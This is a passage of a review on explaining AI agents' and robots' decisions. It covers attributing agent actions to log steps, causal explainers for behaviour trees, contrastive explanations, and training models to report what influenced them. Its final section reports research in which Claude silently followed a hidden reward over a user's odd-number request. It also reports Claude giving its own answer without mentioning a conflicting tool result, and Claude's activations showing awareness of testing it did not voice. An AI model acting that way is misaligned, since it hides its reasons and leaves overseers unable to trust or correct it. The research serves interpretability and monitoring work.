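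Liu and colleagues choose the alternative to suit the auditor's question. For a question about the reservation number, the alternative is to take some other action without committing to 3RK2T9. For a question about the policy, the alternative is to postpone the cancellation and keep working through any conditions the policy sets. Fixed templates and keyword rules generate the sentences that describe these alternatives, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

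A small open model then receives the history up to step 8 and a choice between two options, the alternative and the real cancellation. The program reads off M, the difference in log-probability between the letter for the cancellation and the letter for the alternative. Since a model may favour one letter, the program repeats this with the letters swapped and takes the average:

J = ½ (M₁ + M₂)

The next step measures how sensitive J is to each token in the history. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of J measures how quickly J would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The token's sensitivity, aᵢ, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over the whole list. After two forward passes to get M₁ and M₂, one backward pass computes the sensitivity of every token. In the same tests, leave-one-out needed an average of 41 forward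 passes per question, and ContextCite needed 64.

Sensitivity alone can favour text that affects any choice, such as formatting. The program therefore also computes a relevance Rᵢ, the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the words in the question. It leaves out common words, and also "policy", which would otherwise match a section title. A part of the history with n tokens then scores

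score = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / T)

The program multiplies each token's sensitivity by a factor that grows with its relevance and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of the number of tokens so that long messages do not score higher just because of their length. T controls how much relevance counts. Two of the models use T = 0.1, which gives a token with a relevance of 0.3 about 7.4 times the weight of an equally sensitive token with a relevance of 0.1. The third uses T = 1, which gives it only 1.2 times the weight.

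Three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-2B, Granite 3.3-2B and SmolLM3-3B, each rank the parts. If all three put the same part first, it becomes the source. Otherwise a slightly larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, chooses the source from the parts that at least one model ranked in its top three. For the intermediate evidence, the program adds up the three ranks of each part between the source and the action, and keeps the four with the lowest totals.

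Taking absolute values discards the direction of the influence, a drawback Yin and Neubig also note for this kind of score. A clause that made the small model less likely to cancel could rank as high as one that made it more likely to, so the auditor has to read the clause to tell which effect it had.

### Results by type of question

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, A³Bench, with 1,396 questions about runs from *τ²-Bench* and AgentDojo. The acting model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 1,141 of the questions and Qwen3.5-9B for the rest. In the GPT-4.1 runs, the median history has 23 steps, and the source is usually about five steps before the action. The researchers set aside 100 of the GPT-4.1 questions for tuning and used the other 1,041 in the main test.

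The combined small models found the correct source in 64.5% of cases. The best large model tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found it in 60.4% when given the question, the history and the list of candidates. The small models took 7.4 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 14.1 seconds for Sonnet and 10.5 for the fastest large model, both reached over the internet. The lead in accuracy is less certain than the lead in speed because the 95% intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%) and none of the large models tested is among today's strongest.

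The averages also hide large differences between the question types:

| Type of question | Combined small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy basis | 86% | 54% |
| Origin of a parameter | 37% | 68% |
| Spread of a failure | 42% | 22% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 95% | 99% |

For the cancelled flight, an auditor would do better to use the small models for the policy question and Sonnet for the question about the reservation number. An auditor who used the better system for each type of question would have found the source in about 73% of the test questions.

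On policy questions, Sonnet often chose a general statement of what the agent can help with instead of the specific rule. The small models' template may have helped them, because it already mentions conditions that the policy sets. In both policy examples that Liu and colleagues print in full, the answer is one of these conditions, that the customer confirms. A rule about who qualifies for a refund might be harder for them to find.

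When the small models got the origin of a parameter wrong, 73% of the time they had picked a later mention of the same information. In one run, a customer asked a shop's agent to find a new address in old orders. The postal code 77242 first appeared in an order at step 12, but the method chose step 17, where the agent reused it. The score has no term for which mention came first. An auditor could have found the right step by searching the log for "77242", though a text search would not help with a value the agent had calculated. Always letting the fourth model choose among more candidates raised accuracy on these questions from 37% to 52%.

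The intermediate evidence was less reliable. The combined models and Sonnet each recovered exactly the right set of steps for about 30% of questions. The small models never recovered the exact set on policy questions, even with the right source, because the method does not adjust the number of steps it returns, and the cancelled flight, for example, needs only two.

To check that the ranking follows the question, Liu and colleagues changed only the question in 40 runs. They scored each version by where the method ranked the source for the original question. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague one about the source of the action, and 0.355 with a question of a different type. The drop to 0.355 is desirable because that question has a different answer. Measured against that answer, the method scored 0.695. It was worse at separating two parameters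 of the same action. When the question changed, the score against the original answer fell from 0.515 to 0.180, but the score against the new answer was only 0.506.

The method was tested on older benchmarks without retraining. It found the right step in 24% of one set of Who&When logs and 16% of the other, which is better than the original GPT-4o methods but much worse than newer models. On the safety benchmark ATBench, it found the source of the risk in 39% of runs, compared with 34% for the best general-purpose model.

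### Documentary basis and cause

GPT-4.1 took the actions in the main test, but much smaller models from other developers produced the explanations. *AttriBoT* offers some support for using substitutes, because even a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave leave-one-out scores that correlated at 0.88 with those of a Llama model with 70 billion. But these models belong to the same family, and the shortcuts in *AttriBoT* matched human annotations better than they matched the large model's scores.

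On the Qwen3.5-9B runs, Liu and colleagues could compare substitute models with the model that acted. Two Granite models reproduced the agent's next action much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, but ranked the sources better. The team concludes that a substitute does not need to behave like the agent. The result also suggests that the benchmark does not measure what the agent relied on. If it did, the agent's own model would probably have an advantage, although gradients measure reliance imperfectly.

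The benchmark measures the documentary basis of an action, meaning the text in the history that supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that support is not the same as cause, and *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between sources that support an output and training data that influenced it. For example, GPT-4.1's training alone might lead it to ask for confirmation before any cancellation, in which case the clause would be the documentary basis for the confirmation but not its cause.

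Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how easily a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions with five passages each and had it cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

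The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3% on web texts. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the test and estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but that version had no control without planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation, that a model told to answer only from the passages could cite the altered one without disobeying, because it did contain the words. They did not check how often this applies. Under either interpretation, an auditor who finds a passage that supports a statement cannot conclude that the statement came from it.

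Access to the acting model allows a more direct test. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a failing model's weights to explain why it wrote a wrong token instead of one that would have avoided the failure. On average, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to change the model's choice. However, only 17% of 300 failed agent runs had a clear pair of tokens to compare. Liu and colleagues' templates provide an alternative for every action, but the agent may never have been close to taking it.

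### How far to trust an answer

GPT-5.6 drafted the labels in A³Bench and people reviewed them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 sources that both checked, but agreeing on whether a proposed answer is right is easier than finding the same answer independently. Across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the sources, always because another source was also plausible. The reviewers settled these by discussion.

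Leaving out the flagged questions changes the comparison with Sonnet. The small models still lead 70.4% to 67.9% across all the remaining questions, but Sonnet leads 66.4% to 65.0% when the four question types count equally.

Each new type of question needs its own template and a rule for recognising it. For example, the four types don't cover the question of who authorised an action. The wording of the alternative also affects accuracy, which rose from 39.4% to 42.9% on ATBench when the alternative was better suited to the task.

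The method still misses about a third of the sources. It also always names a source, so if the log lacks the relevant policy, it will rank something else first. The audit rules proposed by Nian and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the result "undecidable". Agreement among the three small models gives some indication of reliability, since the method was right 77% of the time when they agreed on the source and 57% when they did not.

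### What an auditor can write

Liu and colleagues advise using the results to support human judgement, not to replace it. Suppose an auditor has used the method on the cancelled flight and read the log. These are some statements that might go into the report:

| Statement | Can the auditor write it? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent asked for confirmation at step 7 and received it at step 8, as the policy required. | Yes, if the auditor reads the clause as covering cancellations. |
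| The reservation number first appears in the customer's message at step 4. | Yes. A search of the log confirms it. |
| The agent asked for confirmation because of the policy. | No. It might have asked without the clause. |
| No other rule applied to the cancellation. | No. The method names one source and can miss others. |
| The refund complied with the airline's policy. | No. This depends on the refund rules and on the time of booking, which the agent did not check. |
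| The customer is responsible for the cancellation. | No. A source is a place in the log, not a finding of responsibility. |

The log itself is the evidence for the first two statements, so the report should cite the logged steps, not the method's scores. To support the third, an investigator would have to replay the conversation without the confirmation clause and see whether the agent asked for confirmation less often than in unchanged replays.

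## A robot that answers why-questions from a causal model of its task

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents an explainer for robots whose controller consists entirely of explicit rules. Because the rules are explicit, a program can work out what the robot would have done in a different situation. The controller is not a language model, and it always makes the same decision in the same situation. With GPT-4.1, by contrast, nobody can look up a rule inside the model to find out why it asked the airline customer for confirmation.

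The paper's main example is a robot that runs a memory exercise, in which it shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. If the person gets it wrong and the robot ends the task, a caregiver might ask why it didn't show the sequence again. In the example, the answer is that the person's frustration was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have shown the sequence again.

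### From a behaviour tree to a causal model

The robot's controller is a behaviour tree, a common design in robotics and computer games. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick starts at the root and passes down the branches from left to right. The nodes at the ends of the branches are called leaves. A condition leaf checks something, such as whether it is time to end the current sequence, and returns success or failure. An action leaf does something, such as showing the sequence, and can also return "running" if it has not finished.

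The nodes above the leaves control which leaf runs next. A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A fallback node stops at the first one that does not fail, so its later children serve as backups.

These rules are fixed, so a program can turn the tree into a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a function that computes each variable from its direct causes. Every node of the tree gets one variable for whether it ran and one for what it returned, and every action leaf gets a third for the action it selected. Under a sequence node, for example, the second child runs only if the first returned success.

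The tree contains no knowledge of the person or the exercise, so the designers have to add it. They list which facts each leaf reads, which facts it can change and which actions it can choose. They also describe how the facts affect each other, such as how a person's attention affects their engagement. A fact can change during a tick, so the model has separate variables for its earlier and later values. Otherwise, a leaf that reads the number of repetitions and then increases it would create a loop, which this kind of causal model does not allow.

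While the robot runs, it records every change in these facts and the result of every node. To answer a question about an earlier decision, the explainer starts from the first recorded values and applies the changes in order until it reaches that decision. This takes only one run, unlike the replay of a language-model agent.

### One question, step by step

The paper works through a question about a five-node tree. The root is a fallback node. Its first child is a sequence node containing a check and an action, and its second is a backup action. The check succeeds if a fact, A, is true. In this run A is false, so the check fails, and someone asks why it failed instead of succeeding.

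The explainer first discards every variable that cannot influence the result of the check, which leaves four. It then changes these one at a time. For each change, it cuts the variable off from its usual causes, sets the new value and recomputes everything that depends on it:

| Change | Result of the check |
| --- | --- |
| The root does not run | None, because the check never runs |
| The sequence node does not run | None, because the check never runs |
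| The check does not run | None |
| A is true | Success |

Only the last change produces the result the person asked about, so the robot answers that the check failed because A was false and would have succeeded if A had been true.

Other questions have more than one answer. If someone asks why the action after the check did not run, the explainer returns both that the check failed and that A was false, which are two links in the same causal chain. The person can ask further questions to trace the chain back, including into earlier ticks.

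If no single change works, the explainer tries pairs, then larger combinations, and stops at the first size that gives an answer. In the same example, a fact C is true only when A and B are both true. When both are false, the explainer has to change both to explain why C is false. Trying pairs can take much longer, since 100 variables with three other possible values each allow 300 single changes but 44,550 pairs of changes.

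The "smallest" change is the one that involves the fewest variables, so it may still be large or unlikely. Giving a forgetful person a perfect memory counts as one change, and so does shortening the sequence by one symbol. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the answers by plausibility, but their explainer does not do this yet.

### Why the explainer found every cause

Love and colleagues tested the explainer on changes in behaviour whose cause they already knew. They ran a tree twice, changing one fact at the start of the second run, and asked the explainer about the first difference in the robot's behaviour. The explainer passed if the changed fact was among its answers. It passed all 687 tests on randomly generated trees and all 196 on a simulated version of the memory exercise.

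The memory exercise has a tree of 33 nodes and 26 facts, which together give a causal model with 177 variables. The typical simulated person had values of 0.8 for attention, memory and reactivity, and no frustration. Four others each differed in one respect, such as having no memory. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 pairs of runs.

The researchers gave the same information to two open language models, Microsoft's phi4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. The prompt described the task, the tree and the relations between the facts, and included the full record of the run and examples of correct explanations. A simple version asked for one reason, and a complete version asked for several, each with the change that would have led to a different decision:

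| Explainer | Prompt | Found the changed fact | Runs that named a variable that does not exist | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal model | None | 100% | 0 | 0.5 s |
| phi4 | Simple | 6% | 188 | 2.3 s |
| phi4 | Complete | 20% | 161 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Simple | 45% | 8 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Complete | 53% | 31 | 23.8 s |

Some of the nonexistent variables were near misses, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others had no counterpart in the task.

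The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, especially with the simple prompt. The causal explainer returned about ten answers per question on average, and up to 37, while the simple prompt asked for only one. A language model that gave a different valid reason therefore counted as having missed the cause. 59% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 gave a reason that the causal explainer also found, but it found the planted one only 45% of the time. Both models are small and well behind today's best. Love and colleagues accept that a better-designed system of language models might do better, but expect it to keep making things up.

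The perfect score is due in large part to the design of the test. The researchers wrote the rules of the simulated person and gave the explainer a causal model with matching rules. One changed fact had caused the difference, so changing it back should normally undo the difference, and the explainer tries changing each fact on its own. With a correct model, misses would mostly have come from programming errors or from search values spaced too far apart. The test is good evidence that the program works, but it doesn't show whether designers could write a correct model of a real person.

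The explainer is most reliable about the robot's own decisions, because the search runs the same rules that made them. Its claims about the person depend on the designers' assumptions. If a real person answers slowly because the room is noisy, and the model has no variable for noise, the explainer could correctly report that the robot reacted to the slow answer but might attribute the slowness to the person's reactivity. A real robot would also have to estimate frustration, whereas the simulation supplies the exact value.

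Chance is another problem. The simulated person's answers varied, but the researchers fixed the random numbers to make every run repeatable. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) lists noise and uncertainty among the challenges for robots that work with people, along with understanding questions and communicating answers. The 2025 explainer's questions and answers are both formulas, and no users took part in its evaluation.

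### Shorter answers for a particular question

A caregiver is unlikely to want 37 explanations. One way to shorten an answer is to include only what is relevant to the alternative the listener has in mind, as in the contrastive method for language models in the previous section.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply this to the design of a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. Its operator might ask why it went to waypoint C instead of B, and learn that its sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B. A safety inspector might ask why the rover can't go to a spot next to a waste drum. The program would test the instruction without moving the rover and report the rule that blocks it. Luckcuck and colleagues, who had not built the system, also suggest giving less detail in an emergency.

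The rover's main decisions would come from a belief-desire-intention agent, an older type of agent whose reasons are explicit logical statements. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how to shorten such an agent's explanations. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into a kitchen. It could have borrowed a colleague's card or bought coffee from a shop, but could not get any from Ann's office because she was out. A full answer to why it fetched its own card has six parts:

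- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer includes only the second and fifth parts. Both cards would have led to the same kitchen, so the reasons for choosing the kitchen cannot explain the choice of card. In tests on 1,000 random sets of goals and plans, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full answer had more than ten parts.

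Winikoff then tested the answers on people. After he removed careless and inconsistent responses, 104 participants remained. They read about six actions, three by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and the third got none. The table gives the median trust in each system on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Contrastive | Full | No explanation |
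| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(Another passage in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but this does not change the order.) Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. For two of the six actions, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust. In two of the drone scenarios, the full explanation also described the task as guiding a rescuer when the drone was delivering supplies, which may also have reduced trust.

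People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation for two actions and the full one for two others. In one case where they preferred the full explanation, the pancake robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This explains why it did not toss the pancake, but a reader may have wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment. The full explanation mentioned that the first side was ready. In the other case, the drone flew to a charging station, and the contrastive explanation left out its low battery. Letting the listener name the alternative, as Winikoff recommends, would avoid such mismatches.

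The systems in the study behaved sensibly, so more trust was a good result. An explanation of a bad decision should lower trust, but the study did not test whether it does.

### Choosing the wording people accept

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that explains plans that divide work between robots and people, for instance on a building site. A separate planning program makes the plan, and a language model writes the explanation. COMPASS automatically adapts the explanation's level of detail, tone and format to the listener.

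COMPASS first places the listener in one of three groups: AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. It also considers the listener's attention and understanding, which it cannot observe directly. It assumes that another program can estimate them, for example from eye movements or heart rate, and allows for errors by giving each possible level a probability. It then picks the options with the highest expected reward. This approach is known as a partially observable Markov decision process.

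The reward for each option depends on how often people in the same group have accepted explanations that used it:

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

reward = 5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

The factor κ is 1 if the option suits the listener's state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it does not. In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted 29 explanations written as a paragraph and rejected 8, so r was 0.77 and the reward for a listener whose state suited the option was 16.9. After the totals rose to 34 accepted and 57 rejected, r fell to 0.38 and the reward to 11.3, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list. When the same expert seemed tired at the end of the day, COMPASS chose a short explanation with bullet points.

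In a study with 32 people, each participant rated the detail, tone and format of an explanation, then chose the settings they wanted and rated a second one. They did this for a building site and for a farm. The table combines both tasks:

| Group | People | Ratings that rose | Unchanged | Ratings that fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 15 | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| Non-experts | 13 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
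| Finance and administration | 4 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The participants chose the settings themselves, so the study did not test whether COMPASS can infer what people want from their attention or understanding. The settings were also not always noticeable. Of the 19 people who received a detailed explanation of the building plan, 12 described it as a summary.

Acceptance is a common goal in this field. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of research on robots that explain themselves, presents causal reasoning as a basis for more acceptable robots that people can see as credible, safe and reliable. Acceptance matters because an explanation is of little use if people refuse to read it. But the reward in COMPASS has no term for whether the explanation is correct or whether the listener understood it.

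If a site manager rejects a detailed explanation because it mentions a 5% chance that the plan will fail, and accepts a summary that leaves this out, COMPASS would become more likely to choose summaries for that group. COMPASS never instructs the language model to hide a risk, but a less detailed explanation can omit it. In the study, the finance and administration experts gave the second explanations lower ratings overall, yet almost all of them reported that these explanations helped them understand the plan. With only four people in the group, this is weak evidence that acceptance differs from understanding, but training on their ratings could steer COMPASS away from explanations that they found helpful.

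For the nuclear inspector, acceptance would be an even worse target. If the rover replied that it could drive right up to a waste drum, the inspector would have found a fault, and the explanation would have helped by making the rover less acceptable. It would be safer to keep the required facts the same for every listener and adapt only the wording. Designers could then test whether listeners can answer questions about the plan, instead of whether they liked the explanation.

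### The limits of a hand-built model

The robot explainer gives exact answers about one task because its designers have described that task in full. For a different robot, they could reuse the program that converts the tree, but they would have to write a new list of what each leaf reads and changes, and of how the facts affect each other. Love and colleagues suggest learning these relations from data or simulations. This would save work, but a mistake in a learned relation could make an explanation wrong.

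The ticket agent from the earlier sections has no behaviour tree to convert. The relevant facts are whatever appears in its prompt, in any wording, and no explicit rule connects the note about cheap fares to the purchase. A developer could put a language model inside one leaf of a behaviour tree, and the explainer could then work out why that leaf ran, but explaining the model's choice would still require repeated replays.

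Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate approach for self-driving cars in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. Their method, AXIS, simulates altered traffic situations and uses a language model to explain the car's behaviour. Across ten driving scenarios, it improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% with each of five language models. Another language model judged the explanations, so this is weaker evidence than a test with a planted cause. AXIS also needs a simulator, which is easier to build for traffic than for everything an office agent might encounter. Explainers learned from data could avoid that requirement, but they would be less exact than Love and colleagues' search.

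## Training a model to explain what drove its answer

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. If the office worker asks the ticket agent why it bought a ticket for the 07:31, the model writes a fluent reply after the purchase, which can be wrong about what led to it. Researchers have therefore started to train models on explanations that they have checked by experiment.

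### Do models report what swayed them?

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on general-knowledge questions. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model had to end its response with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none".

To find out whether a suggestion had influenced the model's answer, the researchers removed it and asked the same question four more times. Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and suggests 1932, and the model answers 1932. If the model gives 1932 in at most one of the four extra answers, the suggestion was influential and the model should name it. If it gives 1932 three or four times, it would have given that answer anyway and should write "none". The researchers did not score cases where the original answer came up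 twice.

Nine of the eleven models named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 named 55% and 23%, respectively. Zhou and colleagues score the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model names and the share of the others that it leaves out. GPT-5.5 scores highest, at (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, and guessing scores 0.50. A user therefore learns very little from reading "none" under an answer.

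A small open model trained to admit the influence in its written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 there but stayed at 0.50 in the final line, the only part besides the answer that users would see. The researchers then used a method called CREDIT, which trains the model on its own reasoning and answers with the final line replaced by one that matches the removal test. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy in the final line from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on shuffled labels left it at chance, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

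However, a rule that attributes an answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without any training. It does well because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The better test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule does no better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that CREDIT could still tell which of these suggestions had influenced the answer, though most of its remaining errors, about one response in six, came from confusing agreement with dependence.

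The skill carried over only partly to sources of influence that a model had not trained on. A model trained on four sources (users, retrieved passages, tool results and other AI systems) also got better at reporting the influence of others, such as claims of expertise, but a model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of other sources.

### Explanations with a known correct answer

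Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, apply the same idea to a model's internal workings. They run an experiment on one model, the target, and write the result as a sentence. They then train a second model, the explainer, to produce that sentence without running the experiment. The explainer can start as a copy of the target. The target never changes, so strictly speaking a trained copy explains the original model rather than itself.

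One task is to describe the target's internal features. As a model reads, it represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers, called an activation. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that is strong on a certain kind of text. If a feature is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers put the feature's numbers into the explainer's prompt in place of a word and ask the explainer what they mean.

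An automated method produces the reference descriptions by looking for the text on which each feature is strong. GPT-4.1-mini scores how closely the explainer's description matches the reference. For a second score, which doesn't need a reference, another model uses the explainer's description to predict where in a text the feature will be strong, and the researchers correlate the predictions with the real values.

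In another task, the explainer has to predict whether changing some of the target's activations changes its answer and, if so, what the new answer is. For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" and picks a country from a list. The researchers then overwrite some of its activations with ones recorded while it read "Rome is the capital of", a method called activation patching, and check whether the answer changes, for instance from France to Italy.

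The remaining task is the closest to the removal tests in the earlier sections. The target gets a multiple-choice exam question with a hint added, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The researchers run it with and without the hint. Suppose it picks B with the hint and C without it. The explainer receives the question and the hint, and has to say how the answer would change if the hint were removed. Its possible predictions would score as follows:

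| Prediction | Right about whether the answer changes | Right about the new answer | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It would change to C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It would change to D | Yes | No | No |
| It would remain B | No | No | No |

The researchers chose hint wordings that changed the answer about half the time. Otherwise an explainer could score well by always giving the same prediction.

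### Do models explain themselves best?

Li and colleagues call their main hypothesis privileged access: a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They tested this by training two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to explain themselves and each other. The table gives the share of exact matches:

| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | The other model, trained | The target, untrained |
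| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% | 9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 57% | 8% |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 42% | 3% |

The trained copy scored higher in every comparison, but the untrained model's score of 9% looks too low. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, and when the answer did not change, it named the right letter 96% of the time. If the hint left about half the answers unchanged, the untrained model should have been exactly right at least 40% of the time. Training helped, but probably by less than the table suggests.

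The copy could have beaten Llama without introspection, that is, without any information about how the original had used the hint. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint and work out the question again, and it will tend to make the same mistakes as the original, whereas Llama has to guess those mistakes. The patching results also suggest this. When the researchers trained the Qwen explainer without showing it the inserted activation, its score fell only from 64% to 60%, still above Llama's 54%.

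In the feature task, the explainer does have to read the target's activations. Here Li and colleagues compared more explainers, all for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the correlation score on whole activations, which are a harder test because the explainers had trained only on single features:

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Match with reference (out of 100) | Correlation on whole activations |
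| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 97% | 77 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 85% | 77 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | Same model | 40 | 0.43 |

The predecessor explained the target about as well as the target's own copy did, and both did much better than a larger model from the same family. When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, the chat version scored 57 and the copy scored 43. Access to a model's workings therefore seems to depend on having similar activations, not on being the same model. Some of the advantage comes from the format of the activations. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 64 to 74 when the researchers first trained it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own.

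The scores also depend on the quality of the reference descriptions. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed about 28 of the zeros to the explainer and about 44 to a vague or wrong reference.

There is little evidence that the skill transfers to new tasks. Training raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.50 on whole activations and from 0.21 to 0.32 on differences between two activations. Each of the three tasks had its own explainer, so the experiments do not show whether a model trained to predict the effect of hints could also predict the effect of patching, let alone explain why an agent called a tool.

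If there is only one hint to test, running the target twice is also simpler than training an explainer. Training is worthwhile when the experiment takes a lot of compute or when somebody wants thousands of explanations. Li and colleagues recommend checking the explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Translating activations into text

Reference explanations are available only for questions that researchers can already answer by experiment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that does without them. It uses two copies of the target. One translates an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt version ĥ close to the original.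 The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A log would show the tool's result and the final answer, but not where 491 came from. The translations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how strongly internal features influence an output, supported this account.

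The translations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. That is plausible, but translations can still require a lot of interpretation.

An experiment on rewards gives better evidence that translations can capture a cause of the model's answer. A user asked for an odd number, while Claude's standing instructions contained code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

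Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the translations to look for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens from each run. In 4% of ordinary coding sessions, at least one translation mentioned a test. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned a test in its own text. The team also used the translations to investigate why early versions of Claude sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations showed a fixation on the user's supposed native language, which led the team to faulty training data.

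But the translations contain many false statements. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 translator's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about names and 24% about details. Readers can check these claims against the text, but nobody can directly check a claim about what the model suspected or intended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur over several tokens and to confirm them with another method.

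*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether good reconstruction is a sign of truthful translation. Translators normally start by learning from Claude's summaries of texts, but for this experiment Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions. The translator trained on them, for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which matters most for rebuilding the activation. The normal translator also made 92.4% implausible claims, so results may be less extreme for larger models. Still, a high FVE is not enough to make a translation trustworthy.

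Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for tools that read a model's activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models and investigating unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that only reads text could miss more.

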